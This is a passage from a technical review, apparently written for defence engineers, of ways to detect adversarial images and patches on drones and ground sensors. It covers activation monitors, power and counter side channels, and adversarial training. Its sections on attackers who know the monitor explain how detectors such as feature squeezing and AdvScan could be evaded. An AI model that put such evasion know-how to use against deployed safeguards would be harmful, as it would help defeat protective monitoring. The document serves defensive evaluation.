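Suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently. For clean frames of trucks, their averages are 2.0 and 1.0, and their variances are 1 and 0.01. A new frame gives 3.0 and 1.5. The first activation differs from its average by 1.0, which adds 1²/1 = 1 to the distance. The second differs by only 0.5 but adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25, because it normally varies much less.

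The matrix's memory use grows with the square of the number of activations. For 512 activations and ten classes, at four bytes per number, the matrix takes about 1 MB and the class averages 20 KB. This is little memory for a Jetson, but it is four times the permanent storage of the STM32F303RC microcontroller. A layer with 64 activations needs only about 19 KB in total. Storing only each activation's variance, and not how the activations vary together, shrinks the 512-activation monitor to about 23 KB. The smaller monitor would then miss a frame in which every value is normal by itself but the combination is not.

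How well this works depends heavily on the model, so an engineer can't assume that a monitor tested on one model will work on another. In Kaul and colleagues' tests on small photographs, a Mahalanobis monitor was right 91% of the time against PGD on a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, it flagged almost every image and was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. It also scored 50% on larger photographs. The 91% result used a threshold set to flag 15% of clean training images, which at 30 frames a second would mean 270 false alarms a minute.

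The monitor must also be able to read the chosen layer, which may be impossible if a supplier delivers the model in sealed form. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes building counters into the AI accelerator to record statistics of each layer's activations during inference. The counters are meant to detect bit-flip attacks, which alter the stored weights. Because the counters are part of the chip, an engineer could not add them to a board already in service.

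In March 2026, ObjectSecurity, a commercial supplier, announced a conference poster on layer-by-layer monitoring for naval and defence systems. The company promises "minimal overhead in constrained environments", but its announcement gives no figures for speed, memory or detection.

### The prime-quantization detector

Kaul and colleagues' own detector compares the model's activations with the image's pixels. It first rounds each pixel value to a prime number. At two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit determines whether the detector rounds the value down to 0.37 or up to 0.41. Together, the secret bits, one per pixel value, act as a key.

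The detector then looks up the image's nearest neighbours among clean reference images, once by activations and once by rounded pixels. An adversarial image of a truck might have activations close to those of cars, while its pixels have hardly changed. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which can compare groups of points from two different spaces because it compares the distances within one group with the distances within the other. The detector computes three measures of mismatch for the closest neighbours and three for the wider surroundings, and a small classifier uses the six numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

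On small photographs, the detector was right at least 95% of the time against 12 of 13 attacks. It was right 86% of the time against Gaussian blur, which alters pixels and activations in similar ways. The reported accuracies and detection rates imply that it flagged about 2% of clean images.

The method takes 0.12 seconds per image, or about 8 frames a second, and uses about 2 GB of graphics memory. Kaul and colleagues measured the time on images of only 32 by 32 pixels and do not name the machine in their runtime comparison. A camera running at 30 frames a second would deliver three or four frames during each check. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for uses that need high assurance more than very low delay.

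It is unclear why prime numbers should help. Rounding absorbs some small changes, which is part of the explanation. But at a resolution of four decimal places, the largest gap between neighbouring primes is 0.0036, and one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 0.0039, so even a one-step change must alter the rounded value. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that most attacks exceed what rounding can absorb, and report accuracy of about 95% at every resolution from three to eight decimal places. Yet replacing the primes with evenly spaced levels reduced accuracy from 94% to 62%. The paper's mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes. The results would be worth replicating independently before anyone fits this detector to a vehicle.

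### Finding and masking patches

An adversarial patch has to be large and strong enough to still work when seen through a camera, which can also make it easier to find. Patch defences search for the suspicious region, cover or smooth it, and pass the cleaned image to the object detector. Filling the region with black usually works well. If the patch covers only part of a truck's roof, the detector may recognise the truck from the parts that are still visible.

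*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on images of pedestrians, using 94 types of patch and 11 object detectors. Without a defence, the patches reduced the detectors' average precision for people to a mean of 31%. SAC, which uses a neural network to mark the pixels of the patch, raised the mean to 61%. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions unlike clean images, raised it to 77%.

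Zheng and colleagues found that how accurately a defence locates the patch, the only measure some earlier studies used, is a poor guide to how well it protects. A defence called NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. An assessor should therefore measure whether the object detector finds the target again.

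Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as dogs or cartoon characters, are harder to detect. SAC gave no improvement against one such type, and NutNet improved average precision by only 7 percentage points. But those patches were also weaker attacks, reducing precision to 73% without a defence, compared with 34% for a standard patch. Broader training helps against unfamiliar designs. Against one patch absent from SAC's training data, average precision rose from 4% to 71% when Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection.

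PAD was one of the best defences on digital images, but on printed patches photographed from 3, 6 and 9 metres it did worse than many others because it often mistook people for patches and masked them. The same could happen in drone footage. A filter that removes unusual regions might remove a lone truck in an empty field, because the truck is the most unusual thing in the frame.

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for embedded boards that needs no neural network of its own. The filter divides the image into windows, typically 50 pixels across, and calculates how much the pixel values in each window reveal about those in neighbouring windows. This mutual information is unusually high around a patch. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that separates unusual items from the rest, then picks out the most anomalous 1% of windows. The filter replaces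 these windows with simplified versions that keep 85 to 90% of the original information.

On a Jetson Orin with 12 CPU cores, a patch reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, from 80% to 3%. The filter restored it to 68%. On one set of images, the filter raised the person-detection score from 14.28% under attack to 92.86%. Those figures are almost exactly 2/14 and 13/14, so the test may have been very small.

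Chattopadhyay and colleagues run the filter on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, which they say preserves the system's throughput. But the filter takes 0.20 seconds per image and ResNet-50 only 0.06, so the system can process at most five images a second if the filter handles one at a time. They suggest handling images in batches of two to four, which keeps the GPU busier but doesn't remove the delay before each result. They measured the energy use, 15.8 joules per batch, with a laptop's sensors, so the figure is a poor guide to how much battery the filter would use on a drone.

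### Checking across frames and sensors

All the patch defences in Zheng and colleagues' comparison examine one image at a time. A vehicle receives a stream of images, so it can also check how objects change between them. Real objects move and change size in predictable ways, and the tracker already stores each object's recent position and size. Checking for an impossible change therefore takes a few calculations per object and no extra inference.

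Xie and colleagues used a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person. If the pattern halves the height of the tracker's box, a person 10 metres away appears to move to 20 metres away. If that happens in half a second, the apparent speed is 20 metres a second, which is faster than any human can run, and a monitor with a limit of 10 metres a second would flag it. A careful attacker could turn the umbrella into view over two seconds, which lowers the apparent speed to 5 metres a second. Harmless events can also trigger the alarm, such as a person stepping behind a low wall that hides half their height.

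Checking for consistency across frames could also take advantage of the limited range of printed patches. RAND's patches had no effect from above about 30 metres, so a drone descending towards a truck with similar patches might detect it at 60 metres and lose it at 30. Objects generally become easier to recognise as the camera gets closer, so a truck that disappears in clear view during the descent is suspicious. This check can't help if the patch hides the truck from the first frame onwards, because the tracker then has no earlier sighting for comparison.

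To check one sensor against another, software runs a detector on each camera's image and calculates where a box in one image should appear in the other. This alignment is fairly easy on a drone. Suppose the colour and thermal cameras are 10 centimetres apart, each with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide. For a vehicle 80 metres away, the spacing shifts the box by less than one pixel. At 2 metres, the shift is about 28 pixels, so a ground robot has to estimate distance before it can match the boxes.

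When the colour and thermal detectors disagree, which one detects the vehicle gives some information about the cause. A vehicle that appears in colour but not in thermal may be a plywood decoy, a truck with a cold engine, or the target of a thermal attack. A vehicle that appears in thermal but not in colour may be under a net, in shadow or behind an adversarial pattern. Around dawn and dusk, a parked vehicle can be almost the same temperature as the ground, so the thermal detector may miss it even without any interference.

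The two detectors will often disagree even when nobody is attacking. If each independently misses a vehicle in 10% of frames, exactly one of them will miss it in 18% of frames (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The monitor should therefore raise an alarm only after a disagreement has lasted for some time, such as a second. That delay is acceptable for a scouting drone but might be too long for one about to hit an obstacle.

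The check is a substantial burden unless the vehicle already has both cameras. It requires a second camera and its power supply, and an extra inference for each pair of frames. Agreement between the two cameras is weaker evidence than agreement between a camera and radar, because a printed board like Long and colleagues' can fool both cameras in daylight.

### Timings on real hardware

Chattopadhyay and colleagues timed their filter on two Jetson boards. For the other times in the table, the sources do not name the machines alongside the measurements.

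| Check | Image size in pixels | Time per image | Machine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, one squeezer | 32 × 32 | 0.005 s | Not named | Kaul and colleagues |
| Mahalanobis monitor | 32 × 32 | 0.14 s | Not named | Kaul and colleagues |
| Prime-quantization detector | 32 × 32 | 0.12 s | Not named | Kaul and colleagues |
| NutNet | 416 × 416 | about 0.07 s | Not named | Zheng and colleagues |
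| PAD | 416 × 416 | about 30 s | Not named | Zheng and colleagues |
| PatchBlock, person detection | 416 × 416 | 0.78 s | Jetson Orin | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| PatchBlock, person detection | 416 × 416 | 1.38 s | Jetson Orin Nano | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |

The Mahalanobis monitor takes surprisingly long to run. Its formula needs only a few million multiplications for 512 activations and ten classes, far fewer than the model needs, so an efficient version should be much faster.

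PatchBlock's timings give a rough idea of how much a method slows down on a smaller computer. Its filter and ResNet-50 both took about three to four times as long on the Jetsons as on a laptop with a powerful graphics chip. If the prime-quantization detector slowed down by the same factor, it would manage two or three frames a second. That is only a guess, because the machine the detector was originally tested on is unknown. A low-power mode would slow a Jetson further. The AGX Orin's 15 W mode switches off 8 of its 12 CPU cores, and PatchBlock depends on the CPU.

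Whether such delays matter depends on the mission. A drone flying at 1.41 metres a second, the speed of Niculescu and colleagues' quadcopter, covers 1.1 metres in 0.78 seconds. A drone that has to avoid obstacles therefore can't hold back every frame for the filter. A drone counting trucks on a road from 80 metres up could probably wait.

### When the attacker knows about the monitor

Many published detectors perform well against standard attacks but fail against attackers who design around them. A standard attacker tries only to change the model's answer. An adaptive attacker searches for an image that changes the answer and also keeps the detector's score below its threshold. Most detectors look for a side effect of existing attacks, such as fine noise or sharp texture, and attackers can often remove that side effect and still change the model's answer.

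Warren He and colleagues, for example, attacked feature squeezing by adding its score to the quantity that the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises, so that the search avoided images on which the model gave different answers for the original and squeezed copies. Rounding gives the search no useful gradient, so the program restarted several times from random points. Xu and colleagues tried this attack on their own handwritten-digit monitor, which had caught 98% of ordinary attacks, and it evaded the monitor in 68% of attempts. Each image took about 20 seconds to produce, roughly 60 times as long as before.

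Xu and colleagues point out that many of these images looked obviously wrong to a person. When they limited the change in each pixel to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. These findings are less reassuring on a battlefield, because a patch has no such limit, although it covers only part of the scene, and nobody is watching an autonomous drone's camera images.

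Randomizing the rounding cutoffs reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs at once raised it to 47%.

A defence that an attacker can beat may still be worth having if it makes the attack harder, as the toy detector shows. Without a monitor, the attacker must change each pixel by just over 0.0125 to lower the score from +0.5 to below zero. To get past the averaging squeezer as well, the attacker can give all four pixels in a block the same change, which averaging leaves intact. But a block's weights often have opposite signs, so the effects of a shared change on the score partly cancel. On average, the attacker now needs a change of just over 0.033 per pixel, about 2.6 times as much.

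Zheng and colleagues found similar differences among patch defences. Adaptive patches easily got past SAC, because an attacker can calculate how to fool its neural network like any other. PAD remained fairly robust, partly because it relies on a large, complex model that is difficult to optimise against. That model also makes PAD too slow for a moving vehicle, at about 30 seconds per image. Jedi and Zmask look for properties that patches seem to need to work, such as very dense detail or unusually strong activations. An attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. But both defences protected less well than NutNet against ordinary patches, with average precision below 60%.

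The prime-quantization detector relies on its secret key instead. Against attackers who knew the method but not the key, it detected 87% of attacks. Detection fell to 65% when they knew three-quarters of the key, and to 55%, close to guessing, when they knew all of it. An enemy who captures a drone may be able to read the key from its memory. Giving each vehicle a different key would limit the damage to the captured one, but would require calibrating the detector separately for each.

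Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they tested PatchBlock only against existing patches that were not designed to evade it. The results are therefore best read as evidence of protection against attackers who have not prepared for PatchBlock.

A monitor can still stop an enemy who prints a patch from a public design without knowing which monitor the drone carries, or who builds one for last year's software. It can also catch failed attacks. Feature squeezing flagged 20 to 25% of adversarial images that had not fooled the model, and such alarms could warn the defender that someone is testing attacks. Engineers can use recorded alarms as examples for retraining. But the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a frame is safe, especially once a vehicle carrying the same monitor has gone missing. An assessor has to attack the model and the monitor together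 to find out how much protection remains after such a loss.

Tracking checks and a small activation monitor are a sensible first step for the scouting drone in the threat table, because neither needs another inference. A slower patch filter could then examine only suspicious frames. The ground sensor has much less memory but more time, since it only has to work when something passes. It could run its model twice on each vehicle if the extra inference doesn't shorten its battery life too much.

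## Checking power draw and hardware counters

Monitors that check images, activations and tracks all share the vehicle's processor, and a supplier may block access to the activations. An engineer can instead watch the computer's physical behaviour, such as the current it draws or the events its processor counts, for signs that the model is handling an unusual input. Published results for this approach range from nearly perfect detection to no better than chance. Differences in the computers and measuring equipment probably explain much of this variation, but some of the best results also have gaps.

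### Why an altered image might leave a physical trace

A digital chip uses much of its power when bits change between 0 and 1. Suppose part of the chip holds an activation of 3, or 00000011 in binary. If the next activation is 2 (00000010), one bit changes. If it is 200 (11001000), five bits change, and the chip briefly draws slightly more current. An adversarial image produces unusual activations, so it should also produce an unusual pattern of current.

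An ordinary neural network performs the same multiplications for every image, so the running time and the number of operations stay almost constant. They vary only if the software or the chip skips multiplications by zero. An image that activates more units then takes more work. Skipping also changes which weights the processor fetches, which affects the number of cache misses, when the processor doesn't find data in its small, fast memory and has to fetch it from slower memory.

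The monitor uses the model's label to choose which normal activity to compare against. If an attack makes the model label a truck as a car, the activity inside the chip probably still reflects some features of a truck. The monitor therefore compares the power or counter trace with traces recorded while the model processed inputs showing real cars.

### How AdvScan works

AdvScan, the power-based detector from Paul and Zuzak, applies this idea to microcontrollers. It needs only the model's predicted class and access to the chip's power supply, so a buyer can add it to a sealed model without the supplier's help.

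Paul and Zuzak put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line. The voltage across it rises in proportion to the current, from 0.20 volts at 20 milliamps to 0.21 volts at 21 milliamps, so recording the voltage also records the current. They took 5,000 readings while the model computed its last layer. They had compared all the layers of two models, using a PGD example, and found that attacks disturbed the current most in the last one.

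Noise hid the difference between harmless and attacked inputs in a single raw recording. Averaging 150 recordings of each kind made the difference visible, but an enemy may need only one successful input, so the monitor has to work from one recording. Paul and Zuzak found a peak at 26.25 MHz in every recording and attributed it to the chip's own operation. They used a band-pass filter to remove everything more than 10 kHz from that frequency.

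For calibration, they recorded about 100 harmless inputs from each class and picked one filtered recording at random as the class's template. They then calculated the correlation between each of the other recordings and the template. A correlation of 1 means two recordings have the same shape, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose the correlations for "car" average 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

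When the chip later labels an input as a car, the monitor filters the new recording and correlates it with the car template. A statistical test then gives a p-value, the chance that a harmless car input would differ from the average by at least this much. AdvScan raises an alarm if the p-value is below 1 in 100,000.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers and three small models, which recognised handwritten digits, colour photographs and spoken keywords. They attacked the models with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Across 318,400 harmless and attacked inputs, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. Of the missed attacks, 24 were on spoken keywords.

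### What AdvScan costs

A microcontroller can run the whole check using its built-in analog-to-digital converter. One inference took 0.96 milliseconds, and the verdict was ready 2.6 milliseconds after the inference began, so in gated mode the check delays each prediction by about 1.64 milliseconds. The recording takes up 10 KB, a quarter of the STM32F303RC's working memory. Ten class templates in the same format would need 100 KB of its 256 KB of permanent storage.

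The inference time of 0.96 milliseconds looks too short. Even at the chip's full 72 MHz, it allows only about 69,000 clock cycles. Paul and Zuzak name ResNet-20 as their model for colour photographs, and the standard version needs about 40 million multiplications per image. The time may refer to a smaller model or a single layer. Adding 1.64 milliseconds nearly triples a 0.96-millisecond inference but would lengthen a half-second one by less than 1%.

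The alternative is an external converter that takes 105 million readings per second and sends them to another microcontroller. Paul and Zuzak calculated the transfer times from the speed of each type of link.

| Link to the second microcontroller | Time until the verdict | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| SPI, 8 Mbit/s | 13 ms | 79 |
| I²C, 400 kbit/s | 228 ms | 4 |
| UART, 115.2 kbit/s | 871 ms | 1 |

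Only the SPI link could keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second. In passive mode, the alarm arrives up to 0.87 seconds late. Paul and Zuzak give no energy figures, but the extra converter and microcontroller need power, which could noticeably shorten the battery life of a ground sensor left out for weeks.

Each combination of device and model also needs its own calibration. Temperature and ageing change the current, so Paul and Zuzak recommend recalibrating periodically to prevent false alarms. This is hard to do for a sensor hidden beside an enemy's road. The monitor cannot identify whether an alarm was caused by an adversarial input, a failing component or a modified model.

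### Problems with the statistics

Paul and Zuzak print the standard formula for a one-sample t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - \mu_0}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of $n$ values, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\mu_0$ is the value to compare with the average. In AdvScan, the $n$ values are the correlations of the harmless inputs, and $\mu_0$ is the correlation of the new input.

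The denominator is the standard error, which measures how precisely the $n$ values determine their average. With 100 values, it is a tenth of the standard deviation. A single new recording can easily differ from the average by a whole standard deviation, so the standard error is the wrong scale for judging it.

In the car example, the standard error is 0.002. An ordinary car with a correlation of 0.88 would trigger an alarm because it is ten standard errors below the average, even though it is only one standard deviation below. The monitor would flag any car with a correlation outside the range from about 0.891 to 0.909, which would include 64% of harmless cars if the correlations follow a bell curve.

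If AdvScan had worked this way, it would have raised false alarms. The runtime check may instead have used a single measurement ($n = 1$), as Paul and Zuzak describe elsewhere. The formula would then divide by the full standard deviation, which is nearly correct for judging one new recording. In the example, the harmless range would widen to 0.81–0.99.

That explains the lack of false alarms but makes the detection rate surprising. If correlations vary as much for attacked inputs as for harmless ones, the two averages would have to be about eight standard deviations apart for AdvScan to miss so few attacks. Yet Paul and Zuzak say the separation is imperfect, with filtering leaving only a "small gap" between single recordings in the example they plot. The published description doesn't explain this discrepancy, so an assessor would need the code or the raw correlations.

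Paul and Zuzak checked that about 100 correlations for harmless inputs were consistent with a bell curve. A sample of that size provides very little evidence about events with a probability of 1 in 100,000. They don't say how many of the 318,400 inputs were harmless. If 1,000 were, a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3% could plausibly have produced no alarms. With 100,000 harmless inputs, the plausible limit would be about 0.003%.

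Capturing a 26.25 MHz signal directly requires at least 52.5 million readings a second, but the STM32F303RC's built-in converter takes only 5.14 million. At that rate, the signal would appear at a false frequency of about 0.55 MHz, mixed with noise from other frequencies. Paul and Zuzak do not explain how the filter handles this, or report accuracy separately for the two converters. The near-perfect detection and the 2.6-millisecond verdict may therefore come from different set-ups.

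The external converter is fast enough, but its sampling rate is exactly four times 26.25 MHz. This could mean that it takes four readings per tick of the chip's clock, but some converters create false peaks at a quarter of their sampling rate. Repeating the measurement at a different rate would show whether the peak comes from the chip.

### Electromagnetic probes and built-in sensors

Changing currents also produce a weak electromagnetic field, so a probe near the chip can pick up similar information without touching the circuit. In *EMShepherd*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023) tested this on an AI accelerator built from an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. They recorded the field with a probe and an oscilloscope and split each recording into bursts of activity. A neural network then predicted from each burst what kind of object the accelerator was classifying.

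These networks could not always tell apart similar classes, such as shirts, coats and pullovers. Ding and colleagues therefore trained another network, an autoencoder, on how all the guesses normally combine for each class. It learns to reproduce familiar combinations, so a large error means the combination is unfamiliar. If the accelerator reports trousers but the bursts don't fit the usual pattern for trousers, the monitor raises an alarm. Training needs only harmless images.

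On small grey images of clothing, the monitor detected more than 90% of attacked images with a false-alarm rate below 10%. At 30 frames a second, a rate close to 10% would mean almost three false alarms a second. The equipment is also unsuitable for a small vehicle. Each burst gets its own VGG-11 network, and a single VGG-11 is much larger than the protected LeNet-5 model. Paul and Zuzak report a detection delay of 169 milliseconds, which allows about six checks a second.

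A built-in sensor could replace the probe and oscilloscope. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) presents UniGuard, which uses a time-to-digital converter to detect small dips in supply voltage. The circuit works because signals travel more slowly through the chip when the voltage falls. It takes up little space, but it can only be added to a chip whose design can still change, which rules out a finished Jetson.

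### Attackers who know about the monitor

Ding and colleagues argue that it would be extremely hard to design an image that both fools the model and produces a normal electromagnetic signal, because the signal depends on the computation in a complicated way.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan against an attacker who knows how it works and can see its verdicts. The attacker starts with a large change to the input and shrinks it until the alarm stops. In all 500 attempts with each type of attack, the model was right again by the time the alarm stopped. This shows that weakening a standard attack isn't enough to defeat AdvScan, but a serious opponent would do more than that.

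An attacker with a copy of the model could search for an adversarial image that also evades the monitor, as Warren He and colleagues did against feature squeezing. This search would not require measuring any power. To make a truck pass as a car, the attacker would look for an image that the model labels "car" and that produces activations close to those of real cars in the last layer. Since the current depends on the numbers the chip processes, similar activations should produce similar recordings. The attacker could then try the best candidates on a purchased copy of the chip.

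This might fail, because the current also depends on the order of the values and on other details that the search ignores. But it is the obvious attack to try, and AdvScan's results don't cover it. All the attacks in its evaluation altered the input data directly, so there is no evidence yet that it works against printed patches in front of a camera.

### The Jetson experiment

Bouhlal and Brust ran their ship model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a far more complex computer than a microcontroller. For each of ten conditions, they prepared 10,000 clean images and 10,000 altered ones, then trained a classifier on 14,000 of these images and tested it on the other 6,000.

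They compared three sources of information. The first was image features, including brightness, edges and fine texture. The second was profiling of the model, which covered the time each operation took and statistics of its output. The third was board readings from NVIDIA's tegrastats utility, which reported memory use, processor load, temperature and power every 10 milliseconds.

Bouhlal and Brust first processed all the images of one kind together, and noticed that the readings changed as the GPU warmed and its memory filled. A classifier could have learned to recognise a warm board instead of an attack. They therefore processed one image from each condition in turn, so that heating affected all the conditions equally.

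The table shows the AUC for some of the conditions.

| Change to the image | Image features | Model profiling | Board readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.493 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.489 |
| Black and white specks, 9% of pixels | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.501 |
| Black and white specks, 1% of pixels | 1.000 | 0.587 | 0.490 |
| Strong blur | 1.000 | 0.568 | 0.484 |
| Inverted colours | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.491 |

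Board readings were useless in every condition. Profiling did better, but its most informative features came from the model's output map, which gives the probability of a ship at each pixel. Operation times were less informative. The profiling result therefore mostly supports checking the model's output and provides little evidence about physical traces.

The perfect scores for image features also warrant caution, because eight of the ten conditions were general distortions such as noise and blur. Bouhlal and Brust tuned the strength of these distortions to cause errors, but did not use the model's internal structure to design them. In flight, haze, vibration or a dirty lens can blur an image without any enemy action, so a monitor that catches every blurred image might raise constant false alarms in bad weather.

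In real use, operators also would not know in advance which alteration to expect. They could run all ten classifiers on every frame, but the false alarms would add up. Each classifier was tested on a set with 3,000 clean images, and together they raised 75 false alarms. If no two classifiers flagged the same image, the combined false-alarm rate would be 2.5%, compared with about 0.5% for the FGSM classifier alone. The classifiers might also miss a kind of attack that none of them was built to detect.

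The classifiers may have partly learned how the images had been saved. The features included file size, which can differ between an original file and an altered copy even when the pictures look the same. A live camera frame might not have a file size. Bouhlal and Brust don't list file size among the most informative features, but for FGSM they do list the error after recompressing the image as a JPEG. That error depends partly on whether the image has already been through JPEG compression. Saving the clean images again with the same software as the altered ones would remove this clue.

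### Readings from a workstation GPU

Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021), in *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, had more success with similar readings, despite taking them only about every 30 milliseconds. They tested 14 attacks on 12 models running on a workstation GPU. With all the attacks mixed together, the monitor's accuracy reached 81% on handwritten digits, but only about two-thirds on the better models for small colour photographs. Accuracy for some individual attacks on digits was above 90%. Power draw was the most informative reading.

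Attacks on digits may be easier to detect because the images' backgrounds are almost all zeros, so adding faint noise there gives the chip many more non-zero numbers to process. Entirely black or white images were also easy to detect. Zoppi and Ceccarelli instead suspect that the larger models for colour photographs made the differences harder to observe.

The way Zoppi and Ceccarelli collected the data probably helped the classifier too. The GPU processed images of one kind for 15 seconds at a time, so a reading could reflect a series of attacked images. This is partly realistic, because a drone circling a painted truck would also see it in many consecutive frames. But they shuffled the readings before dividing them into training and test data, so readings from the same 15 seconds could end up in both. The classifier might therefore have recognised temporary conditions such as the GPU's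 temperature. They alternated harmless and attacked runs to reduce this bias, but that does not prevent the overlap.

### Hardware performance counters

Many processors have built-in counters for events such as cache misses. *AdvHunter* (2024), by Manaar Alam and Michail Maniatakos, uses these counters to detect attacks on a model that reveals only its final label. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, a combination of several bell curves, to normal counts and flags inputs whose counts fit poorly. Bouhlal and Brust cite its best accuracy as 99.25%, from cache misses, while Paul and Zuzak list 98.74%.

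An earlier experiment was much less encouraging. Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani found in 2020 that a weak FGSM attack changed some processor counters by about 1%, but not consistently enough to detect the attack, according to Bouhlal and Brust. Different software could explain the disagreement, since cache misses should depend strongly on whether a program skips zeros. An engineer would have to repeat the measurement with the exact software the vehicle will run.

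*Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes counters designed for neural networks. For each layer, an AI Performance Counter records figures such as the number of zeros, the average activation and the number of operations. A monitor that uses these figures achieved up to 98% accuracy. However, Rahaman and colleagues trained and tested it only on DeepFool, an attack that searches step by step for the smallest change to an input that alters its label, so the monitor's performance on other attacks is unknown.

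Despite the name, they collected the figures with software attached to the model's layers. In practice this is activation monitoring, and it won't work on a sealed model. The counters in *BARE-AI* are built into the accelerator, and a small control circuit writes their readings to dedicated memory. *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* describes AI Performance Counters as passive and low-overhead, which should be easier to achieve in hardware than with added software.

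### Why the results conflict

The studies measured very different things, at very different speeds.

| Source | Computer | What it measured | Time between readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Zuzak | Microcontroller | Supply current | About 10 nanoseconds with the external converter | 99.987% correct |
| Ding and colleagues | FPGA accelerator | Electromagnetic field | Thousands of readings per burst | Over 90% detected, under 10% false alarms |
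| *AdvHunter* | Processor with event counters | Cache misses and other events | Counts events during inference | Up to 99.25% correct |
| Bouhlal and Brust | Jetson AGX Orin | Board power, load and temperature | 10 milliseconds | About 50% correct |
| Zoppi and Ceccarelli | Workstation GPU | GPU power and other driver readings | About 30 milliseconds | Below 60% to above 90% correct |

AdvScan's external converter could take more than a million readings in the 10 milliseconds between two tegrastats readings. Suppose an attack raises a 15-watt board's power by 1%, or 150 milliwatts, but only during the last layer, which takes 0.05 milliseconds. Averaged over 10 milliseconds, the increase is 0.75 milliwatts. Tegrastats reports power in whole milliwatts, so the change would be almost invisible even on an idle board.

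A Jetson runs a full Linux system, and Bouhlal and Brust point out that tegrastats readings include the activity of every other program. They also suggest that the attacks changed the computation too little to stand out from this background. A microcontroller usually runs little besides the model and performs its operations mostly one after another. The GPU on a Jetson performs thousands of operations at once, so their effects on the current partly average out.

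Faster readings would help, but they might not be enough. Zoppi and Ceccarelli blame slow sampling for much of their monitor's weakness, yet they took readings more slowly than the Jetson did and got better results. The size of the model, the software and the way images follow one another must also matter. A useful experiment would be to attach a fast converter to the Jetson's GPU supply line, run the ship model again, and compare its recordings with tegrastats readings for the same images.

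Until someone does that, board-level readings are a poor basis for detecting adversarial images on a drone. They are easy to collect and may still reveal overheating or a stuck program, but processor time for adversarial detection is better used for image, activation or tracking checks. Power monitoring looks more promising for the ground sensor, because a microcontroller's current is easier to interpret. Before relying on it, an engineer should record the current while several copies of the device process thousands of harmless inputs, in both hot and cold weather, and count the false alarms.

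## Making the model itself harder to fool

Every monitor uses time, energy or extra equipment during the mission. Engineers can also change the model before deployment so that attacks fail more often, doing most of the work on a server with plenty of power. Some changes made mainly to save energy, such as storing the weights with fewer bits, may also affect how easy the model is to fool.

### Training on attacked images

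Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, along with their correct labels. The best attack depends on the model, and the model keeps changing as it learns, so the software has to compute new attacks throughout training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as a min-max problem:

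$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \; L\left(F_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $F_\theta$, $N$ is the number of training images, and $\epsilon$ is the most the attacker may change any pixel value. The inner part (max) looks for the change $\delta_i$ that makes the model most wrong about image $x_i$. The outer part (min) adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on those worst-case images. Bartoldson and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/255.

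The toy detector with 400 weights of +0.1 or −0.1 shows how adversarial training changes a model. A clean truck scores +0.5, and FGSM lowers the score by 0.8. Suppose 100 of the pixels, around the wheels and cab, contribute +0.4 to the clean score, and the other 300 contribute only +0.1 in total. The attacker can exploit each of those 300 weights as much as any other, but they add little to detection, so the training might set them all to zero. The clean truck then scores +0.4, the same attack lowers that by only 0.2, and the detector still reports a truck. The attacker would now have to change each pixel by more than 0.04 to hide the truck, up from 0.0125.

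The weak clues did help with some images, though. Suppose a truck in deep shade gets −0.05 from the 100 strong pixels and +0.1 from the rest. The original detector scores it +0.05 and finds it, but the hardened detector scores it −0.05 and misses it, even without an attack.

The inner search slows training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the usual ten PGD steps per image, each training step takes nine times the normal compute, so a detector that normally trains in ten hours would take almost four days. *Generalist++* (2025) used three PGD steps instead of ten to make training on a large image collection practical. The defender needs this extra compute once per model, not once per drone, but needs it again for every retraining, for example after the enemy starts painting trucks in stripes.

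The protection is only partial. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Bartoldson and colleagues' best model classified 74% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a demanding set of four attacks. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however large the models become. People do no better on such images, because some of the altered pictures no longer look like the objects they are labelled as. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level through scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of today's large GPUs.

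### What it costs in accuracy and speed

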